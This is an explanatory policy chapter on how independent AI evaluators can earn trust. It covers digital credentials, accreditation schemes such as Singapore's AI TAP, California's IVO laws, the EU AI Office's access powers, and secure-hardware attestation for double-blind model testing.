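Accreditation would help the regulator more than the developer. The assessment covers competence and independence to some extent, but the developer worries mainly about the laboratory's computer security, and a promise of confidentiality does not show that its computers are secure. Kalkar and colleagues would add separate physical and cybersecurity checks on the evaluator and its staff, run by the body that approves evaluators or by a contractor.

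### Presenting and checking a credential online

A paper certificate still looks valid after the accreditation body withdraws the accreditation, and anyone can copy it. Digital credentials address both problems. The best-developed general format is the Verifiable Credential, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web. Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reports that version 2.0 became a full standard in May 2025. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it and a verifier checks it. UN/CEFACT's *Credentials API*, a guide from the United Nations body for trade standards, lists its basic contents: the issuer's digital identity, the claim, the time of issue and a digital signature.

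UN/CEFACT has also adapted the format for test results and certificates. Its *Conformity Credential* describes a pilot version, since superseded, and gives a battery certificate as an example. The evaluator could use the same fields for its cyberattack test.

| Field | What the evaluator might enter |
|---|---|
| Assessed product | The model's name and version, with the hash of its weights |
| Standard and criteria | The published description of the test and the pass mark |
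| Conformance | True or false |
| Authorisation | A link to the evaluator's accreditation |
| Auditable evidence | A link to the encrypted prompts and transcripts, with their hash |

The last field is useful to an evaluator whose test is secret. The evaluator can keep the prompts encrypted and give an auditor the key only if somebody disputes the result. The auditor can then use the hash to confirm that the evidence has not changed since the evaluator issued the credential.

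When the regulator receives this file, its software makes three main checks.

1. It looks up the evaluator's public key and checks the signature. A separate record has to link that key to the real organisation.

2. It looks up the accreditation. The evaluator wrote the authorisation field itself, so UN/CEFACT treats the entry as "only an unverified claim" until the verifier has followed the link. The link should lead to the accreditation body's own register or to a second credential, signed by that body. The regulator compares the name, scope and dates. It also checks that the accreditation body is on the list of mutual-recognition signatories, because a dishonest evaluator could set up a false accreditor with a convincing website.

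3. It checks that the issuer has not revoked the credential. In *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, Longley, Sporny and Steele describe a compact method for this. The issuer publishes a long string of ones and zeros and assigns each credential a position in it. In the version used by iSHARE, a European data-sharing scheme, 1 means revoked or suspended and 0 means active. The regulator downloads the whole string and reads one position, so the issuer does not learn which credential it was checking.

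The accreditation and the test result each need their own revocation check. An accreditation body might later suspend the evaluator for poor work without anyone having reviewed this result, and the regulator would then have to decide whether to keep trusting the result.

No accreditation scheme for AI evaluators appears to use this format yet. Developers of AI identity systems have applied it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a platform from the company Indicio that gives agents credentials showing what they can do and are permitted to do. *AgentDID* (2026), a research proposal, includes a sample credential with an agent's score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a test of planning and tool use. Under the proposal, issuers must have "the appropriate qualifications", so someone, such as an accreditation body, would still have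 to decide who qualifies.

Accreditation bodies have begun to build some of the tools for proving credentials themselves. DAkkS's *Digital accreditation symbol* describes a mark from Germany's national accreditation body that lets an accredited organisation prove its status online in real time. The mark is for accredited organisations generally and has no special provision for AI. According to the minutes of its July 2026 meetings, the UN/CEFACT group was still revising the part of the UN format that matters most here, which is how a credential should show who vouches for an assessor.

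### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer can also present credentials, most likely a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to run its work. The certifier audits that system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for these certifiers.

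This part of the chain is already operating. UKAS assessed a first group of seven certifiers in a pilot programme, and 12 more were applying. BSI (2025), the British standards and certification company, announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first to gain UKAS accreditation for this work. It is also accredited by RvA, the Dutch national body.

A valid certificate shows that an accredited certifier examined how the developer manages AI and found that it met the standard. The regulator can reasonably conclude that the company has someone responsible for AI risks and procedures for dealing with them. The certificate is not direct evidence of whether a given model will help with a cyberattack. A developer could follow its procedures, discover that the model is dangerous, record the danger and release the model anyway, if its own rules for acceptable risk allowed that.

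*Closing the AI Trust Gap* quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who criticises process-based approaches in general for describing the steps an organisation took and leaving out the results. The paper compares AI with cars, whose buyers want to know how the car performs as well as how the factory built it.

One advantage of management-system certificates over test reports is that a company's procedures usually last through many versions of a model. A regulator could use the certificate as evidence that the developer will probably notice and handle a new problem, and use the evaluator's report to assess the model itself. The regulator should also check the certificate's scope, which might cover only one part of the company.

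### Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Singapore accredits firms that test AI systems, so its programme is much closer to the running example than the certifiers of management systems are. The programme, AI TAP, belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A minister announced it on 18 May 2026. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the foundation says businesses have trouble finding a capable AI testing firm because nobody has clearly defined what makes one qualified.

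The programme launched on 14 October 2026 with five accredited firms. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names them as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were among the seven companies that The Straits Times listed in May as showing early interest.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out what it assesses:

- **Technical competence.** The foundation compares the testing services that a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit, which covers five main risks in applications built on large language models.
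- **Good standing.** The firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore.
- **Finances and operations.** It must be financially sustainable and have the staff and systems to take on work.
- **Business scope.** What it says it does must match what it can do.

Applicants pay no fees. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply for renewal and meet any updated requirements. The foundation says that accreditation covers a documented scope of work and certain risks, and does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. It also says that an assessment does not cover later changes to the system, or problems that arise when a customer connects it to other software.

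Such a credential could help a business choose a tester. Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung told The Straits Times that many testers may just run publicly available question sets or generic attack prompts against a client's system, which he considers a starting point at best. If the foundation can distinguish those firms from ones that design tests for the client's application, it will tell customers something they could not easily learn themselves. How well it does this depends on how many weak applicants it turns away, which the size of the first group to receive the credential does not show.

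For the evaluator and developer in the running example, AI TAP has several gaps. It accredits firms for testing generative AI applications, such as a hospital's chatbot. Its published criteria don't mention testing an unreleased frontier model for dangerous abilities, or the security of the firm's own computers. The track-record requirement puts newcomers at a disadvantage, much as developers' own preferences do, and the Singapore business requirement could exclude a small foreign institute. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers, which is good for a young industry but gives the accreditor an interest in those firms' commercial success.

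Recognition abroad is also a problem. Singapore's member of Global ACI is the Singapore Accreditation Council, as SAC confirms, and AI TAP belongs to a different body. A foreign regulator may decide that the foundation's judgement is sound, but it can't rely on membership of the mutual recognition arrangement to make that decision. A common testing standard would make the decision easier. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the country's proposal for one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and *red teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

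### Certificates for individual evaluators

Accrediting a firm does not establish that the people it sends to the developer are competent. In December 2023 researchers and auditing executives founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors to address this. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reports that the group planned a code of conduct, a training curriculum and, eventually, a certification programme. One of its founding principles was that auditors should answer to the public or a regulator and have no financial ties to the company whose product they examine.

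Rumman Chowdhury, who helped launch that association, also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues, which proposes a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential. Candidates would show that they can design an evaluation, apply the methods, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. The credential is modelled on a certificate in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Holders of one of the privacy association's other certificates, in privacy, must recertify every two years, and Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to recertify periodically too. An accreditation body would check the organisation that issues the certificate, and an evaluation firm's own approval would depend on its staff keeping their certificates up to date.

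Testers can already obtain a more basic qualification, the certificate in AI testing from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB). Candidates must first hold its general certificate in software testing. According to ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0*, the new syllabus takes three days to teach and adds dedicated material on large language models. Certificates from version 1.0 remain valid without a new exam, so a developer that sees "certified AI tester" on a CV cannot assume that the holder has passed an exam on language models, let alone that they can test one for dangerous abilities.

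### Staged designation

Kalkar and colleagues state that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators exist. They add that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and their existing contractors. If they are right, an accreditation body would have trouble finding assessors who understand the work and have no connection to the applicant.

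The claim is too strong as stated. Singapore has published criteria and accredited five firms, and UKAS has accredited certifiers of AI management systems since 2025. But those schemes cover testing applications and auditing company procedures. An evaluator that tests whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks still has no obvious scheme to apply to, so the claim largely holds for that kind of work.

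They propose introducing approval in stages. An oversight body would *designate* organisations as IVOs, or formally recognise them as qualified. The body could be a government agency or a private non-profit, but it should not carry out evaluations itself. (The next section covers some American states that have begun to legislate for such designation.) At first, the body would judge only applicants' technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and quality controls, which it can already verify. Once researchers have shown which test methods support which conclusions, it would also require the use of those methods.

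Each designation would cover a defined kind of work. In an example from Kalkar and colleagues, an IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess cyber capabilities. An organisation without all the necessary skills could join a consortium, as long as one member remained accountable for the whole job. Small organisations would face lighter paperwork, so a two-person institute could provide detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of hiring a compliance team.

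The oversight body would also inspect finished evaluations, including a random sample and any with high stakes or credible complaints. The IVO would have a deadline to correct minor faults. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the IVO would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could have its approval revoked. These inspections matter more than the first approval because they show how an evaluator behaves when it evaluates a real developer's model.

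Staged designation would give a newcomer somewhere to apply, and a narrow scope would limit the damage from a mistaken approval. But a politician or customer could easily take a first-stage designation as proof that the evaluator's tests work, when it would show only that the evaluator has suitable staff and keeps proper records. Organisations that gain early approval would also have a motive to resist tougher requirements later, particularly if they expected to fail them. Short terms are a sensible defence because organisations would have to meet the current requirements to renew. AI TAP already uses short terms. Its first accreditations expire in October 2027, and the foundation can raise the requirements before it renews any accreditation.

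## Trust conferred by government licences and legal powers

An accredited evaluator can show that it is competent, but a developer can still refuse it access. Singapore's programme does not give accredited firms a right to test anyone's model. People who want a larger role for the state argue that only a public authority can both vouch for an evaluator and require a developer to give it access. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. An evaluator with no prior relationship with those companies can hardly count on that goodwill.

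A government can license evaluators, compel developers to give access, or do both. In *licensing*, an official body examines evaluators and names the ones it considers fit. Under *compelled access*, the law requires a developer to open its model or records, usually under threat of a fine. If the government in the running example only licensed evaluators, the evaluator would have an official credential but might never see the model. If it only compelled access, the developer would have to let someone in but could choose the least demanding evaluator available.

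### Voluntary designation under SB 813

California's licensing law, SB 813, received Governor Gavin Newsom's signature on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of designating IVOs. An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency has to consider at least four things:

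- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable measures of them
- whether its staff have enough technical expertise
- how it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is free from the control of the company it assesses.

An IVO may take payment from that company at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The four criteria omit computer security, the developer's main worry about an evaluator it doesn't know. The agency must consider security only when deciding whether to suspend or end a designation, along with misrepresentation, poor records and conflicts of interest. The four criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add security, and developers have good reason to ask for it. The criteria also refer to a system or model "in operation", so it is unclear how much a designation would mean for tests of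 an unreleased model.

Designation gives an IVO no right of access. SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. A developer's incentive to be audited comes from the courts. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A law firm's summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

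An early draft offered developers much more. According to the versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If one of them had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing could prove otherwise. This would have given developers strong reasons both to give evaluators access and to look for lenient ones. Legislators dropped the presumption, so the final law creates a credential that puts little pressure on developers to give its holders access.

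### Compulsory registration under AB 1405

On the same day, Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, which is compulsory but applies to auditors rather than developers. The official digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), describes a public register run by the same agency. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit* in California without registering. Auditors pay an annual fee and show their registration number in advertisements. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

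To register, an auditor provides its contact details, a description of its services, any accreditations it holds, the laws it audits against and its standard procedures. Registration therefore shows who the auditor is and which rules it has accepted. It does not show that the auditor is competent, which IVO designation is meant to establish.

The conflict rules are more demanding than the application:

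- The auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement.
- It may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company during the audit.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months.

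The 12-month cooling-off period applies only to people arriving from the developer. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version only prohibits them from seeking a job there during the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and apply to work there soon afterwards. The general rule on conflicting interests might cover a prior understanding between them, but this would be hard to prove.

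Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, Mondaq notes. If a model causes harm several years after an audit, investigators can find out what the auditor saw. Each report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It ends with a signed and dated statement that the auditor complied with the law. This statement does not certify that the model is safe.

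Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules because they already answer to the California Board of Accountancy. Accounting firms can therefore enter the market more easily than a small AI laboratory, although they may know much less about language models.

The evaluator with the secret prompts might not have to register. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53, a 2025 California law, already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so checking whether a developer does so would probably count as a covered audit. Sending a model several hundred prompts to see whether it will help with a cyberattack probably wouldn't count unless a state law required the test.

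### The deadlines after Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom told the agency to work faster. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets these dates:

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes the application process and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
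| Unregistered auditors may no longer conduct covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Neither SB 813 nor the order sets a date for the first designation. The enacted text requires only that the agency have its rules ready, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the law as requiring designation by 2028. An evaluator that wants to be an IVO cannot apply until the agency publishes those rules, which could be as late as May 2027.

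### California's attempts to make audits compulsory

California has come close to requiring audits before. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and let the Attorney General demand the unredacted report, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislation database. Newsom vetoed it, CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The following year's SB 53 at first required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

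The order reopened the question by asking the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on several possible changes to the law. One would require every large frontier developer to host designated IVOs on site, which would make the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a legal requirement. Another would have IVOs verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers must already file.

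Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Under the plan, the state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House technology official, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

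The report would combine the two powers that SB 813 kept separate. The state would license IVOs and, CalMatters reports, could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical skill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, continually assess models with sufficient access to them, and give regulators their unredacted findings. A regulator had only METR's word that OpenAI's cuts to the Hugging Face report were harmless, but under the proposal it could read the cut material itself.

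The recommendations have no legal force until legislators pass them, and legislators could not introduce new bills before 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to act quickly after taking office in January. In the statement CalMatters quotes, he mentions incident reporting and the authority to shut models down, both of which the report recommends, but not licences or compulsory testing, so those proposals may move more slowly.

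### Connecticut, Illinois and the federal bills

Other American legislatures have combined the two powers differently. The table draws on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| | Connecticut pilot (HB 5222) | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates evaluators | The state selects up to five IVOs | No designating body specified in the survey; auditors must be qualified professionals | The Department of Commerce would license IVOs |
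| Who must be audited | No audit duty listed | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| How often | No interval listed | Every year | Every six months |
| From when | Passed in May 2026; no start date listed | 2028 | No date until Congress passes it |
| Status | Enacted | Enacted in July 2026 | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

Illinois comes closest to giving unknown evaluators an opportunity, because each large developer will need an auditor every year from 2028. But the developer has to find one it considers qualified, and it may well prefer a firm it knows. Connecticut instead gives up to five organisations official standing and lets the state see how they perform before anyone has to hire them. Established organisations are likely to have an advantage there too, because there are so few places.

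The FRONTIER AI Act, which has sponsors in both parties, is the only one of the three that would require both a licence and regular access. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give the main licensing role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence, and Virginia has asked a state commission to assess whether IVOs would be feasible and useful.

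### How the EU AI Office can demand a model

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office compel access to *general-purpose models*, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and it does not have to license evaluators before using this power. Article 92 sets out how it can evaluate a model.

1. The office needs one of two grounds. Either the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or the office wants to investigate risks on a European scale from one of the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

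2. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This can settle a simple concern without anyone touching the model.

3. The office consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

4. The Commission requests access, either through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. The request has to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing.

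5. The office carries out the evaluation, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it. These may come from the scientific panel or elsewhere, but they need relevant expertise and must be independent of every AI developer.

6. If the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about large-scale risks, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce them. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

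If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Under Step 5, the Commission could appoint the evaluator in the example as an expert, and the evaluator could then test the model without persuading the developer that it was trustworthy. The Commission would both vouch for the evaluator and compel access, but only for one case. The evaluator couldn't use the appointment to start an evaluation of its own, and the Commission would have to know about the evaluator before appointing it. Article 92 leaves the procedure for selecting experts to separate rules.

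Most outside testing in Europe is likely to take place under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. Developers choose whether to sign the code, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those with the most capable models promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions: when a new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, and when they have searched early and found nobody qualified. Under the code, an outside evaluator is adequately qualified if it:

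- has significant expertise in the risk in question, along with skill and experience in evaluating models
- has suitable security for its information and premises
- has agreed to protect any confidential information it needs to see.

These criteria include the security requirement that SB 813 leaves out. The code also bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's permission, which addresses evaluators' fear of losing their prompts. But no official body checks evaluators against the criteria in advance. The developer first judges whether an evaluator meets them, and the AI Office can question that judgement later. A newcomer therefore has no certificate to show that it meets the published standard, and a cautious developer could conclude that no suitable evaluator had applied.

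### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

The American and British governments have their own testers, who mostly rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. CAISI is part of NIST. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand access to a model. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

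Such access can be extensive. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given AISI versions of its models that do not refuse harmful requests, as well as unpublished details of its safeguards. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A developer under compulsion might have supplied only what the request named. Voluntary access can therefore produce more useful results than a legal demand, but it lasts only as long as the developer agrees to it.

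The institutes are a useful test of whether public authority can create trust between strangers without compulsion. The British institute opened in November 2023 with no record of its own, and by June 2024 Anthropic had given it a new model to test before release. Its status as a government body seems to have earned it much of the trust that a private evaluator builds through years of contract work. However, several of its staff came from AI companies, and the developers knew that governments could legislate if they refused. A government licence alone would not give a small institute either advantage.

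The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than these testing agreements. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The commitment to an external auditor doesn't require a company to accept one it doesn't already know. The accord could still increase demand for auditors, and it gives the public commitments to hold the companies to.

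### A licence stops at the border

Critics of licensing point out that a licence is useful only where people accept the authority that issued it. A French regulator would have no duty to recognise an independent verification organisation (IVO) designated by California. Even within the United States, an evaluator could face different rules in California and Connecticut.

SB 813 partly addresses recognition across jurisdictions. As far as practicable, the agency must align its criteria with existing auditing standards and accept audits that companies obtained to meet substantially similar requirements. Mondaq cautions that acceptance is not automatic, because someone has to compare the two sets of requirements and identify the gaps. The provision helps foreign work count in California, but a Californian designation would count abroad only if other governments chose to recognise it, much as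 accreditation bodies recognise one another under ISO standards. A federal licence would solve the problem between American states but not between countries.

Compelled access crosses borders more easily. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The AI Office could therefore demand access to a model trained in California, even if the developer had never heard of the experts the Office appointed. California's advantage is that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to its executive order. But a developer could avoid the AI Office by keeping its model off the EU market, and California can do little about a foreign laboratory that does no business in the state.

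### Whether agencies know enough to judge

Developers understand their own models better than any agency does, and the best specialists can usually earn more from developers than from a government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a response to this. The law lets developers design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and has public bodies check what the developers claim. Even simple oversight costs money. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, mainly for enrolling auditors and handling complaints (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Those tasks are much easier than judging whether a test for cyberattack skills works.

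Supporters answer that an agency can bring in outside experts. California must convene working groups that include AI safety experts, and the Commission can appoint outside scientists. Governments have also recruited people able to test frontier models, at CAISI and AISI. This is a good answer for compelled access, where a few capable experts can carry out a particular evaluation and defend it.

It is less convincing for licensing, because the agency has to recognise a good test to choose among applicants, and borrowed experts may disagree about what a good test is. The November recommendations have IVOs write the test procedures, which gives the hardest technical work to the people best able to do it. But an agency that could not have written the procedures may struggle to notice when an IVO has made them too easy. Occasionally having two IVOs test the same model would help, because even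 a non-specialist can see when their results differ.

### Capture by the companies under examination

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry comes to control the licensing system that oversees it. Kalkar and colleagues warn that mandates without sound institutional design leave oversight open to this. They also worry about political or ideological capture. A government could revoke the licence of an evaluator whose findings embarrassed a company it favoured.

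Industry already has ways to gain influence. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, so employees of the assessed firms will help shape the rules for their assessors. Evaluators also depend on the companies for their work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, CalMatters reports. People also move between industry and government. One author of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Such moves are legal and ordinary, and they may improve an agency's understanding, but they make it harder to find officials with no past or future employer in the industry to consider.

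The usual defence is to disclose these ties and punish abuse. A designated IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. If it removes confidential material, it must describe what it took out and why, and keep the full text for five years. Having rivals in the working groups may also help, since a company has little reason to support a rule that favours only its competitor, but this offers no protection when all the companies want the same weak rule.

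Evaluators under private contracts are at least as exposed to such pressure, but a captured licensing system can do more damage than a captured contractor because the public will take the state's approval as independent evidence. The risk grows if audits become compulsory, because licensed evaluators would then have guaranteed customers and a strong interest in keeping newcomers out. The main safeguard is revoking licences, which works only if the state is willing to close down an evaluator that the companies are happy with. The November report also suggests that the state consider choosing the evaluator for each job.

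## Trust proved by secure hardware and cryptography

With contracts, accreditation and licences, strangers must trust somebody, whether a long-standing partner, an accreditation body or the state. Many engineers and cryptographers would rather give both sides evidence that they can check themselves. The evaluator would then not have to rely on a promise that nobody will log its prompts, and the developer would not have to rely on a promise that nobody will misuse its weights. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) claim that computing on secure hardware lets the two sides "agree on the same computation without having to trust each other". They write for Tinfoil, a company that sells this kind of computing.

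If they are right, newcomers gain the most, because a two-person institute with no track record can run the same checks as METR and get the same result.

### Inside a trusted execution environment

A TEE is meant to shut out even the computer's administrator. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the operating system cannot read the TEE's memory, and the TEE disables the tools programmers use to watch or alter a running program.

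Trask and colleagues explain that the chip protects a TEE's memory by encrypting everything in it with a new key, which the chip creates each time the TEE starts and destroys when it stops. A cloud company's employee who inspected the memory directly would find only scrambled data. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia's H100 offers similar protection on a GPU, the type of chip that runs large models.

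None of this helps if the software inside the TEE leaks. If it includes a remote-login service, for example, an administrator could let the chip sign its report, then log in and change the code. Builders of these systems therefore remove remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and restrict outgoing messages. The remaining software, from the lowest layer of firmware up to the test program, is called the *trusted computing base*. A flaw in any layer could expose both sides' secrets, so both need to know exactly which software is running.

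### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the evaluator and developer decide to run the cyberattack test in a TEE that one of them rents from a cloud company. They first agree on the code it will run, then use remote attestation to confirm that the TEE is running that code.

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control. Engineers call this *measurement*. If anyone has changed a line of code in any layer, at least one hash will differ.

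2. The TEE generates a temporary pair of keys. It keeps the private key inside its protected memory and puts the public key in its report.

3. The evaluator sends the TEE a random number that it has never used before, called a *nonce*. The developer sends one of its own.

4. The chip uses its own private key to sign a report that contains the hashes, the temporary public key and the nonce.

5. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also looks for its own nonce, because a cheat could otherwise replay an old report from a machine that was honest last week.

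6. Each party compares the hashes in the report with the ones it expects from the agreed code.

7. If everything matches, the evaluator sends its prompts and the developer sends its weights, both encrypted so that only this TEE can read them. If anything differs, they send nothing.

The TEE runs the test, releases the score and shuts down. Both parties receive evidence from the TEE before revealing anything, so neither has to reveal its secrets first. This avoids one form of the bootstrapping problem.

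Step 6 works only if each party knows which hashes to expect. Trask and colleagues rely on *reproducible builds*, software prepared so that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. The evaluator can then rebuild the program from public source code and compute the hash, or ask an auditor to do it. Without reproducible builds, a hash would show only that the machine is running some fixed program, not which one. If someone substitutes a different program, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the original and publishing the mismatch.

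The regulator also has to check a result from a run it didn't witness, on a machine that no longer exists. In *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026), the TEE signs the result with its temporary private key, and the matching public key is already in the hardware's report. Anyone who has the signed result and the report can check them months later. CACTEE's certificates can also record facts that hold only during the run, such as the machine's location, which would matter to a regulator whose laws restrict where companies process data.

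### Letting each side hide its code

In the classic example of a joint secret computation, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that a TEE is running it, send in their balances and receive the answer.

An AI test is harder because the programs contain secrets too. The developer's code for running the model may reveal the model's design, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal the test. But if either side hides its code, the other can't tell whether that code copies data out of the TEE.

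Trask and colleagues avoid this problem by observing that large programs consist of very small operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, which nobody regards as trade secrets. Each party may redact the sensitive parts of its code. Software in the TEE then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. The evaluator still doesn't know how the model works, but has good reason to believe that the model's code can't leak the prompts.

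The results could also leak the model's weights, since a dishonest evaluator might write a scoring program that outputs pieces of them disguised as scores. In Trask and colleagues' system, code runs only after both parties have approved it, and the evaluator receives aggregate figures. This protects the developer but limits red-teamers, who often read a model's answers, notice something odd and write new prompts to follow it up. They can't do that with aggregate figures alone.

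### The Gemini pilot

The Google DeepMind pilot mentioned earlier, announced on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), used this system. Besides AVERI's test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its own unpublished prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Whichever party launches the TEE in this system can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

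The pilot is the best evidence so far that a developer's lawyers and security staff will accept such an arrangement, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models or about parties with no prior relationship. The test used a single H100 and Flash Lite, which is at the lightweight end of Google's range, although Google calls it "frontier class". The participants also had an existing connection, since OpenMined lists Google among its early funders.

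The pilot ran on Google's own cloud. If it had run on another company's cloud, the evaluators would not have had to trust Google as much, but Google would have had to send its weights to a competitor's data centre. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Evaluators and developers with no prior relationship could then start from a published procedure and have less to negotiate.

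### The Attestable Audits prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a regulator or a customer check an audit it took no part in. The evaluator and the developer each load their encrypted material into a TEE. The TEE runs the test and publishes the result, with the hardware's signed report, in a *transparency log*, a public record that anyone can inspect.

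| Goal | Meaning in the running example |
|---|---|
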